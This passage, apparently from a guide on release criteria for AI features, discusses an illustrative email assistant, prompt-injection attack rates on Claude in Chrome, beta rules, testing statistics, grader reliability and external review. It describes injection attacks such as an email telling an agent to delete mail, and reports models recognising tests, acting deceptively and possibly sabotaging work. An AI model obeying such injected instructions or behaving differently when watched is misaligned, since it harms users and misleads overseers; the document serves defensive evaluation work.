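Each user has about a 7% chance of losing at least one thread in six weeks, whether in the beta or after launch, unless the team adds protection to the beta. But the company can repair the damage more easily in the beta. If a support worker needs 20 minutes to find and restore a thread, the beta creates less than 13 hours of work, while the launch creates 50,000 hours, enough to keep more than 200 people busy full time for the same six weeks.

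For F1, the formula has to count attacks instead of uses. At F1's rate of 3 in 200, one hostile message to every user would cause seven or eight leaks in the beta and 30,000 after launch. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of success, someone who sent 100 different messages to a single inbox would have about a 78% chance of getting through at least once, and capping the beta at 500 users would not lower that chance.

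F3 is the hardest case for the rule that S1 blocks both stages. Suppose each user drafts ten messages a week, and 1 message in 100,000 expresses suicidal intent. The beta would then produce 0.3 such messages, and at F3's failure rate of 2 in 50, about 0.01 expected failures. After launch, the expected number would be 48 in six weeks. Someone who cared only about expected harm would let the beta go ahead and fix F3 before launch. Delaying the beta would also delay the discovery of other failures.

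The strict rule is still better here. The beta would almost certainly contain no case of F3, so the company would learn nothing about it by waiting, and it has to do the work before launch anyway. Waiting makes sense only for failures that real use will help the team understand.

### What beta conditions can and cannot contain

Inviting users lets the team exclude those a failure would especially harm, such as a law firm or a clinic. It also distorts the results, because people who volunteer for unfinished software tend to be patient and attentive, and will probably notice a missing thread more often than the public would.

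Consent makes it fairer to expose someone to a risk, but only if the invitation describes that risk. "The assistant may delete the wrong thread, and you can restore it" is more informative than "this is a beta". Capping the number of users limits the total harm but doesn't reduce the risk to each person.

Disabling a capability is the strongest condition to place on a beta, because it prevents the failure instead of limiting the damage. But the beta then provides no evidence about that capability. If the assistant cannot send mail during a six-week beta, finishing the beta without incidents is not a reason to let it send mail at launch.

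Undo works for harms that stay inside the product and that users notice. Close monitoring shortens a failure if someone on duty has the authority to switch the feature off. In an email product, monitoring can also intrude on users' privacy, since staff may have to read private mail to check what the assistant did. The company can reduce the intrusion by logging actions and reading messages only when a user reports a problem.

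Some harms remain whatever the conditions:

- **Harm to third parties.** The 500 users agreed to take part, but the people who write to them did not. F1 exposes both.
- **Harm to children.** Inviting only adults doesn't keep children out of the mail, or away from a family computer.
- **Irreversible harm.** A small beta makes a death or a leak less likely, but the team can repair neither.
- **Illegal conduct.** Data-protection law has no general exemption for betas, and some material is illegal to produce even once.

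F1 involves at least two of these, so the company has to remove the ability to send rather than rely on consent and a cap.

### Claude in Chrome, from pilot to general availability

Anthropic took a more permissive view with its browser extension. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) describes an attack that combines elements of F1 and F2. An email disguised as a message from the user's employer asked for the mailbox to be cleaned up and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary. Without the new defences, Claude deleted the user's mail, but with them it recognised the message as a likely phishing attempt.

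That attack was one of the 123 test cases, covering 29 scenarios, used to measure the pilot's attack success rate of 11.2%. The new safeguards cut the rate from 35.7% to zero on a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as those using form fields invisible to people. Anthropic ran all these tests in an experimental autonomous mode, in which Claude asked for approval less often. Most of the 1,000 pilot users had some protection that these figures don't reflect, because Claude normally asked before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Users could also withdraw Claude's access to any website.

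Under the illustrative table, a success rate of 11.2% for attacks that can leak or delete mail would block even a pilot. Anthropic's conditions lowered the risk to the pilot users, but the people who wrote to those users had no way to consent. However, there is some evidence for Anthropic's argument that it needed to learn from real browsing, because it now trains its models on a library of attacks collected partly by monitoring real use. A team following the table's stricter rule would have had to gather such attacks more slowly, or in a pilot without access to private mail.

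Anthropic wanted the rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release. This was a loose blocking criterion, but it had no number or named test, so outsiders could not tell when the company had met it.

Anthropic first widened access on November 24, 2025, when it moved the extension from research preview to beta and opened it to all Max plan subscribers. It supported the decision with a new test, in which an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment and combined techniques known to work. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 7.6% of attacks succeeded with the original safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. Against the smaller Haiku 4.5, the rate fell from 11.1% to 2.4%. The company added that a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

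The feature gained capabilities as Anthropic opened it to more users. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome Release Notes* (2025) list scheduled tasks and an option to approve a plan once and let Claude carry it out without asking again. Users could also choose between models, including Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so their risk depended partly on which model they chose. On December 18, Anthropic opened the beta to all paid plans. According to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025), users could now record workflows for Claude to learn and could direct the browser from the desktop app. In the announcement, Anthropic cited months of real-world testing but gave no new attack rates.

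At general availability in August 2026, Anthropic also reported that, on the harder test that had replaced the original, 16.7% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025. In the test that supported the wider beta, 1.4% of attacks had succeeded against much the same combination. The stronger attacks are the most likely reason for the gap, though other differences between the tests may explain part of it. A release criterion such as "below 2%" therefore means little unless it also names the test. A team that adopts a harder test should also run its previous model and safeguards through it, as Anthropic did.

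Almost no attack in the harder test succeeded against the newest models and safeguards. On this evidence, the launch version was much safer than the beta, even though Claude now approves most of its own actions by default. Anthropic also relaxed its restriction on financial websites. The pilot blocked them, but Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* states that Claude asks for permission before opening them.

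The tests covered only one route of attack, instructions hidden in web content. A few weeks before general availability, *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that researchers considered a weakness involving other extensions still open. After the launch, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described how malicious extensions could manipulate several browser agents, including Claude in Chrome. A launch criterion based on one kind of attack needs a separate rule for handling reports of other kinds.

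### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft planned to skip a limited release of Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves pictures of the screen so users can search for things they have seen. It announced the feature on May 20, 2024, and intended to offer a preview on all Copilot+ PCs, a new class of computer, on June 18. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Reverses Windows Recall* (2024) reports security researcher Kevin Beaumont's warning that attackers could steal a user's entire history on the computer with a few lines of code.

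Microsoft at first kept the release date and changed the design. In *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), it announced that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, that users would have to prove their presence to search it, and that Windows would decrypt snapshots only after they had done so. On June 13, five days before the planned release, Microsoft withdrew the broad preview and planned to offer Recall first to members of the Windows Insider Program, who volunteer to try unfinished versions of Windows.

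The theft of a complete screen history would be S1 in the email company's scheme, because nobody can take back the stolen screenshots and they include messages from people who never used Recall. It would block a beta as well as a launch, so releasing Recall to a smaller group would not have been enough without the redesign. A design review could have found the problem before a beta, since it lay in how the software stored its data. Microsoft mentions early internal testing of Recall, but the results it reports are about how much people liked the feature and how they used its controls.

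The redesign took until September. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes encrypted snapshots, an isolated area of memory for processing them, a filter for passwords and card numbers, and an option to remove Recall from Windows. Microsoft's own attack specialists spent months reviewing and attacking the design, and an outside security company did its own review and penetration test. Microsoft did not publish the company's name or findings, so the public cannot judge how reassuring the outside review was.

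The first Insiders received Recall on November 22, 2024, according to Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). In June the company had promised it "in the coming weeks". Insiders with AMD and Intel computers followed on December 6. General availability came on April 25, 2025, ten months after the original date, and Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft launches Recall to Windows 11 general availability* (2025) describes a gradual rollout. The delay embarrassed Microsoft, but redesigning the storage would have been much harder after millions of computers had started filling it.

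### GitLab's criteria for each stage

Few companies publish their rules for moving a feature from one stage to the next. GitLab, which makes a platform for software developers, publishes two sets. Its *Support for features in different stages of development* covers all features, and its *UX maturity guidelines for AI-assisted features* adds criteria for the usability and output quality of AI features.

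| | Experiment | Beta | General availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched on by default | Never | Never | Allowed |
| Risk of data loss | Possible | Low | No problem that would require notifying customers |
| Serious vulnerabilities | No standard deadline for fixes | No standard deadline for fixes | None, unless top executives accept the risk in writing |
| Log of security-relevant events | Not required | A plan | A working log |
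| People who try out an AI feature's design | None required | 6 staff | 6 outside users |

GitLab also applies an "incident response test". The team imagines that the feature is at the next stage and the known risk has become a real failure. If the company would then declare an incident and rush out a fix, the feature isn't ready. The test needs no formula and makes excuses difficult. Twenty-five thousand missing threads a week would certainly be an incident for the email company, so F2 fails the test.

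GitLab also requires more than a customer's consent. When several customers share a platform, one who opts in to an experiment or beta must not create a risk for the others. This is close to the principle that blocks F1, but GitLab's rule protects only its other customers, and F1 also harms people who have no account with the email company.

The criteria for AI output are looser. GitLab requires both beta and generally available features to reach "quality goals set by the team", but it sets no minimum for those goals and no deadline for setting them. Testing with six users can show that a design is confusing but will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 400 requests. GitLab has stricter requirements for high-risk features. When confidence in the output is high, the team needs at least 500 evaluations focused on the risks, several sessions with ten or more outside users, and explicit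 leadership approval before general availability. When confidence is low, the feature should not proceed, and anything beyond an experiment that is off by default needs leadership approval.

GitLab's guidelines define risk both as how likely a feature is to produce harmful or incorrect results and as how much harm it could do. F1 succeeds in only 1.5% of attacks but can expose medical secrets, so a team could call it low-risk under the first definition and high-risk under the second. The email company avoids this ambiguity by recording severity and rate separately.

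### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

European law draws a similar line between testing a system and releasing it. The EU AI Act places most of its duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These duties normally apply when a company places a system on the market, meaning that it first makes the system available in the EU. Article 60 allows companies to test high-risk systems on real people before that point if they meet certain conditions. Under the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, a temporary real-world test counts as placing the system on the market unless the company meets all of these conditions, even if the company calls the release a test or a beta.

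activeMind.legal's *Article 60* sets out the conditions. The company submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and waits for approval, although silence for 30 days counts as approval where national law allows it. In most cases the company also registers the test. The test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more if the company notifies the authority and explains why. Participants normally give informed consent beforehand and can withdraw at any time, without a reason, and have their data deleted. People who are vulnerable because of age or disability need appropriate protection. Qualified staff oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides.

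After a serious incident, the company must report it and either reduce the danger immediately or suspend or end the test. The company remains liable for any damage, and the Act's bans on certain practices apply during the test and afterwards.

An ordinary email assistant would probably not be high-risk, so the invented company would not need this procedure. Its rules still agree with the law on F1, which would fail the reversibility condition because nobody can reverse the forwarding of private mail. But the Act requires consent only from the "subjects" of a test, which it defines as people who participate in it. Someone whose letter is in a participant's inbox does not clearly qualify, so the illustrative table protects bystanders better in this respect.

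The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, extended Article 60 from the listed high-risk uses to AI in several kinds of regulated product. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives August 2, 2026, as the date the extended testing rules began to apply. Regulation 2026/1744 also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, for the listed uses, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Until then, most of the duties that Article 60 lifts do not apply anyway, so companies have little legal reason to choose an approved test over an immediate launch. That reason should become much stronger once the postponed duties begin.

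### When "beta" is only a label

One objection to having two sets of criteria is that companies can call a product a beta, apply the easier criteria, and ship unfinished work to millions of people who click "accept" without reading. The cases above give this objection some support. Microsoft first planned to release Recall as a "preview" to everyone who bought a certain kind of computer. When the feature reached general availability, Microsoft's *Responsible AI and trustworthy innovation on Windows* (2025) still called it "Recall (preview)". Claude in Chrome was in beta when it opened to every paying subscriber in December 2025. Anthropic's safety advice still describes it as "in beta in the Chrome browser", although the company has announced its general availability.

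A good argument for large betas is that people from different organisations give better feedback. For that reason, an older GitLab policy, which still appears in GitLab's *Support for Experiment, Beta, and Generally Available features*, told teams never to limit a feature to staff and to release it as an experiment instead. Users had to opt in, which makes this policy different from the sceptic's example. But more varied feedback doesn't protect third parties, and GitLab's current rules allow staff-only testing.

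The objection is right about the label, and the email company can answer it by tying the criteria to exposure. The beta column applies only while the release has at most 500 invited adults, the agreed powers are switched off, and the end date has not passed. If the marketing department opened the beta to 50,000 people, F2 would cause 3,750 wrong deletions in six weeks, far more than a small team could restore by hand. A release of that size has to meet the launch criteria, even if the company calls it a beta.

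A product that meets those criteria may still need to grow gradually, perhaps because the servers cannot handle everyone at once. GitLab has a separate stage for this called "limited availability", which has fewer users or platforms but the same security requirements as general availability. The email company could use such a stage to grow from 500 users to 2 million in steps.

The end date also needs enforcing, because otherwise the beta gradually becomes a launch that nobody decided on. Article 60 allows a test to run for at most a year, including the extension. Six weeks is enough for the email assistant, and if the team wants longer, it should have to explain what it still expects to learn.

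## How much testing a blocking criterion needs

Suppose the email company changes its assistant to stop F1, the leak that occurred in 3 of 200 attacks, and repeats the test to see whether the finding still blocks the release. This time none of the 200 attacks succeeds, which only just rules out the old rate of 1.5%.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose each trial produces a failure with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

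(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same bound for small medical trials. Drug-safety specialists call the approximation the "rule of three", and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. If only 20 of the 200 attacks were in Spanish, the clean result would be consistent with a rate of up to 14% in Spanish mail.

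For all 200 attacks, the bound is 1.49%. An unchanged assistant with a true rate of 1.5% would still produce a clean test 4.9% of the time (0.985^200). The 95% describes how often the bound would hold over many tests. It is not the probability that this assistant's rate is below the bound, which also depends on how likely the fix was to work before the test.

Even 4.9% is too favourable to the fix, because the calculation treats 1.5% as the known rate. Three successes in 200 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 4.3%, and at 0.5% an unchanged assistant would pass 37% of the time. Comparing the two rounds avoids this assumption. If the fix did nothing, three successes spread at random over the 400 attacks would all fall in the first 200 about one time in eight.

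Stricter limits quickly become expensive:

| Rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Leaks at that rate if each of 2 million users received one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 199 | 30,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 200 |

A zero-failure test can also reject a good feature. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. For less severe findings, the team can decide in advance to allow one failure in about 4,740 trials, which supports the same 0.1% bound and raises that assistant's chance of passing to 32%.

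### Reruns and similar test cases

The calculation assumes that the team runs the test once. If it reruns the 200 attacks up to ten times and stops at the first clean result, an unfixed assistant passes about 39% of the time (1 − 0.951^10). This can happen without dishonesty, as when an engineer blames failed runs on a slow server and restarts them, or a team tests ten useless fixes in turn.

The simplest remedy is to count every run. Ten runs make 2,000 attacks, in which an unfixed assistant should fail about 30 times. If the team expects to test several versions, it can instead divide the permitted 5% chance of error among them. With ten versions, each gets 0.5%, and the number of failure-free trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% rises from 2,995 to 5,296. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies a less strict correction of this kind to every comparison, including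 those a user might prefer to leave out.

Similar test cases cause a less visible error. Suppose the 200 attacks consist of 20 basic ideas, each in ten wordings. If an assistant that resists one wording always resists the other nine, the team has run only 20 independent trials, and the bound is 14% instead of 1.5%. Real cases fall in between. Statisticians measure the overlap by the correlation r between results within a group of m cases, and divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r. With r at 0.5, the 200 attacks are equivalent to about 36 independent trials, and the bound is 8%.

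*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that even "exact" intervals assume independent questions. The usual fix is to resample whole groups of cases instead of single cases, as *evalci* does. But this doesn't help when a test finds no failures, because resampling 200 zeros always gives zero. The team then has to assume how correlated the cases are or, more cautiously, count each basic idea behind the cases only once.

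A test needs new attacks to measure how well the assistant handles variety. It also needs to repeat the same attack many times to measure how often chance alone turns a safe reply into a harmful one.

### Attackers who adapt and retry

Attackers study the defence and change what they send, rather than drawing messages at random from the company's test set. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks tuned to defeat each one. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the defences, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap, with attacks succeeding up to 50% of the time against defences that had done well on a fixed test. The researchers in the 2026 study had selected its 40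 cases as vulnerable, so its figures overstate the average risk.

The same thing can happen when a model improves. Evaluators at NIST, the US standards institute, found that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor, but the attacks' success rate rose sharply once the evaluators developed new ones specifically for it. A clean rerun of F1's original 200 attacks therefore shows mainly that the company has fixed those 200. The new round needs attacks that testers wrote after seeing the fix.

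Attackers also retry, so a team has to measure how often an attack succeeds over repeated attempts as well as on a single one. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been over 99%. The team can't calculate the rate for repeated attempts from the single-attempt rate because some targets evidently resist almost every attempt while others fail quickly.

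The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. The news site VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attackers had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% had succeeded by that point.

Newer models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers try, zero successes in 129 would still be consistent with a true success rate of 2.3%.

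Published figures often leave out one of the two measures. The 1.4% that Anthropic reported before the wider beta of Claude in Chrome is a rate per attack, and doesn't show how often a persistent attacker got through. VentureBeat compared four large developers in spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic published success rates by number of attempts. A company that uses a model from one of the other three will have to run its own tests of repeated attempts.

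### How reliable automatic graders are

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for adverse events when it reports none. In tests of AI features, thoroughness depends largely on the grader, the program that decides whether each output counts as a failure. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, a true failure rate of 0.1% appears as 0.08%, and the team needs 3,744 clean trials instead of 2,995.

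F1 needs no judgement, since a program can check whether private mail left the test account. A program can also check F2, because the testers know which thread the assistant should have deleted. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within their assigned limits, counts violations that a program can verify and adds a language model's verdicts only where the program's check isn't enough. It reports the program-verified count separately as a lower bound.

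Grading F3, the message about suicide, does need judgement, and language models vary widely as graders. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), a grader matched human labels on about 94% of 5,000 decisions, but only because harmful responses were rare. It missed 76 of the 146 responses that people had marked as harmful, mostly those with an educational or explanatory tone. With a grader that misses this many, the team would need about 6,250 clean trials to show a failure rate below 0.1%.

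Other graders miss a smaller share of unsafe responses. In *SARSteer* (2025), the grader missed 3 of 186 unsafe responses but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a miss rate of 9.6%, but this divides 26 missed violations by all 270 responses, including the safe ones. Its other figures imply that about 196 responses were unsafe, which makes the miss rate 13%. A team needs the 13% figure to adjust a sample size.

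Deliberate attacks make grading harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four graders with 6,642 human labels on the results of attacks and found that the graders were, on average, only slightly better than chance. People labelled only outputs that another grader had already flagged, so the sample contained few easy cases and can't show how many harmful outputs that first grader missed. Using a panel of graders did not reliably fix the problem, because the graders sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong answer.

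A grader's reliability also depends on the subject and language of what it grades. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that graders were fairly reliable on overt harm such as violence but unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance, and that their consistency varied with the language. The email company should therefore check its grader on messages like those in F3, in both English and Spanish.

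*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relation between what a grader reports and the truth:

Reported rate = true rate × share of failures caught + (1 − true rate) × share of safe outputs flagged

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relation to adjust the pass limit. Suppose the grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs. A limit of 0.1% on the true failure rate then becomes a limit of 1.079% on the reported rate, while a feature that never fails would have a reported rate of 1%. Telling those two rates apart would take tens of thousands of trials.

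Having people read everything the grader flags, about 30 outputs in 3,000, takes less work. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures the grader misses. To estimate those, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a calibration set labelled by both people and the grader, and includes that set's uncertainty in the final confidence interval. If the grader catches 40 of 50 known failures, its true catch rate could be from about 66% to 90%. At 66%, the number of clean trials required rises to about 4,540.

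### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

If a test of n uses finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n, which still allows up to about three failures in a deployment of the same size. Most tests are far smaller than the deployment, so researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a query with a safe answer today may get a harmful one on the thousandth try. For each query they estimate p, the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. If 1/n is the share of queries that reach a given score, extreme value theory predicts a straight line for the riskiest queries:

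log(1/n) = a × score + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten points and extend the line to predict the worst query in a much larger deployment. In one experiment, they asked models for instructions for making dangerous substances and used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, it was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler statistical method did so in 72%.

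A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, though much better than no estimate. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. The forecast also assumes that the mix of queries stays the same after launch and that no attackers adapt, which is the more serious limitation for F1.

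Estimating p by brute force takes many samples when p is small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number needed by altering a model's internal activity so that it produced harmful outputs more often, then giving each harmful output less weight according to how much more likely the alteration had made it. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. They also showed why one answer per request is too few. When given each of 313 harmful requests once, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Rewording one request raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

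The method requires access to the model's weights, so the email company would have to ask its supplier to use it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies and produces estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. However, the researchers generated artificial prompts and studied only excessive length and repetition, and they warn that their estimates are not rates to expect in deployment. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its sampling on questions likely to cause errors, and found that failure rates still differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models with over 99.9% accuracy.

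Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated even lower probabilities, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, though only in very small models and for single words. The best estimator in their tests depended on whether underestimates or overestimates were considered worse. For an S1 finding, the team should prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

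OpenAI has tested forecasts of misbehaviour rates against real releases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. They fixed their graders and recorded predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 before looking at results from actual use. Across several releases, when a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts in the same categories. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5.

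The approach was also more realistic. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled almost all conventional tests as tests, but did so for only about 5% of real or simulated conversations. A model that can recognise a test may behave better in it than it does with users.

Two results are reasons not to rely on the simulation alone. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were no more accurate overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. It also underestimated one deceptive behaviour, in which the model used a browser as a calculator while appearing to search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

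The email company could use a version of this method for F2 by replaying beta users' tidy-up requests with their permission. It would not work for F3, which on the earlier assumptions occurs once in 2.5 million messages, because OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000. The launch would produce only about 1,200 messages expressing suicidal intent in six weeks, so the company can write that many test messages and measure F3 directly. The present 50 tests are far too few, because a fix that did nothing would still have a 13% chance of passing them all.

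### Writing a criterion that a test can settle

A usable criterion specifies everything that somebody could otherwise adjust after seeing the results. For F1 at the public launch, it might read:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Test set | 2,995 attacks, none a variant of another, and 59 adaptive attackers with 100 attempts each |
| Version | The dated model, hidden instructions and filters planned for launch, with every launch power switched on |
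| Number of runs | One, with every result counted |
| Grader | A program that checks whether private mail left the test account |
| Bound | 95% upper bound below 0.1% per attack and below 5% per persistent attacker |
| Date fixed | Before testers see the fixed version |

The 59 comes from the same formula, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. The first row is the hardest to satisfy, because few teams can write 2,995 distinct attacks. A company that can produce only 300 should claim a bound of 1% and decide whether that is acceptable. If not, it should leave sending switched off.

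A single S1 event should block the release, even if the upper bound is within the limit in the table. One leak in 10,000 attacks gives an upper bound of about 0.05%, well inside that limit, but an attacker who finds a message that works will send it again, to everyone, so the average rate no longer describes the risk. A leak that a user reports during the beta should also block the launch, even if testing found no leaks.

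Under this rule, a team may be tempted to test less, because more testing will find more S1 failures. Setting a minimum test size in advance limits that temptation. The rule also means that some features will never pass with all their powers, which is reasonable when the harm is permanent.

A good test result should not settle the matter alone either. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, discussed an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 prompt injection attempts. The rule of three would put the success rate below 0.05%. He still advised against deploying a system where such an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed.

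## How to arrange external review and what a sign-off means

People who build a feature tend to test for the failures they already have in mind. An external reviewer, a person or organization outside the company that examines the feature or the evidence about it, may think of others. External review also gives users some reason to believe results that would otherwise come only from the company. The strength of that reason depends on what the reviewer could examine and exactly what they stated in the sign-off.

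### Four statements that pass for a sign-off

"Outside experts signed it off" can refer to statements of very different strength. Suppose the email company hires a security firm to attack its assistant before the public launch. The firm might write any of these:

| Statement | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Report of findings | "Two of our 3,000 attacks leaked private mail." | Whether the company should launch |
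| Attestation | "We tested this version for hidden-text attacks in March." | Whether the assistant passed |
| Recommendation | "Do not launch with sending switched on." | Whether the company will listen |
| Veto | "The launch may not go ahead." | Whether the firm is right |

An attestation is the easiest review document to misread. Business customers who ask about security often receive a letter confirming that a penetration test took place, and the testing firm can truthfully write that letter even if it found a serious leak. A report of findings contains much more, but it isn't strictly a sign-off, because somebody still has to compare the findings with the blocking criteria.

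Reviewers also mix these forms. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It also found several supporting claims weak, suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had distorted the results, and recommended further investigation. A company could quote the agreement and leave out the rest, so readers need the full review.

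According to OpenAI (2025), a Safety Advisory Group drawn from several departments makes recommendations to the company's leaders, while the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company resolves the committee's concerns. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. But the committee is part of the board, so it is not an external reviewer. Outside the company, the power to block a release belongs mostly to regulators and to platforms such as app stores.

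The email company could promise in writing not to launch while any finding its security firm grades S1 remains open, and let the firm say publicly if the company breaks the promise. This would be better than giving the firm a veto by contract. A veto would protect the decision from a manager with a launch date, but few firms would want the liability, and a company that dislikes vetoes can hire a lenient firm.

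None of this helps if the reviewer hasn't done the work. The independent adviser on the safety case for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft endorsed analysis it had not properly checked. A review also doesn't help much if the reviewer answers to the company. This was a weakness of the system under which Boeing's own employees certified parts of its aircraft for the US regulator.

### Choosing a reviewer

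No single reviewer can judge all six of the email assistant's findings.

| Reviewer | Can judge | Needs access to |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration testers | Whether an attacker can break into the software around the model | Test accounts, design documents and preferably source code |
| Red team | Whether deliberate attacks make the feature misbehave, as in F1 | The launch version with every power switched on |
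| Domain experts | Whether a reply could hurt a real person, as in F3 | Test conversations, the severity scale and a chance to try their own cases |
| Certification auditors | Whether the company follows its stated procedures | Policies, records and staff |
| Government institutes | Whether a large model has dangerous abilities | Early versions of the model, some without safeguards |
| Embedded assessors | Whether a developer's claims match what happens in training, testing and internal use | Internal models, logs and staff, for weeks or months |

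Penetration testing and red teaming overlap, and many firms sell both. Either one examines the product more directly than certification does. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers how a company runs its AI work, so the email company could hold the certificate while F1 still leaked mail. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute work mainly with the developers of the largest models, so an ordinary product team can't count on their help.

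Two less familiar kinds of review suit smaller companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls the first a methodology review. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise the method and results instead. It changed the procedure in response, and published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The email company could ask a statistician to review its test plan in the same way. This would take a few days and might catch the mistake of counting ten wordings of one attack as ten trials.

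The second is expert probing. OpenAI asked biology specialists to try their own scenarios on a model that refuses nothing, and to score how much its answers would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, which tries to break particular safeguards. For F3, people who work in suicide prevention could write messages like those they see, including indirect ones that the company's 50 tests probably lack.

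A small red team is useful mainly for the failures it finds. If it finds none, that is only weak evidence that the product is safe. Suppose six skilled attackers each spend a week on F1 and none succeeds. If they were a random sample of the determined attackers the product will face, the upper bound on the share who would succeed, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%. Meeting the company's 5% criterion would take 59 attackers with no successes, so the company would have to add automated attackers that use clearly different strategies.

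Each reviewer with access also gives attackers another possible way in. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models in March 2026. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive and treated both incidents as near-misses. The email company should give reviewers test accounts filled with invented mail, which is all they need for F1 and F2.

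### Running the review

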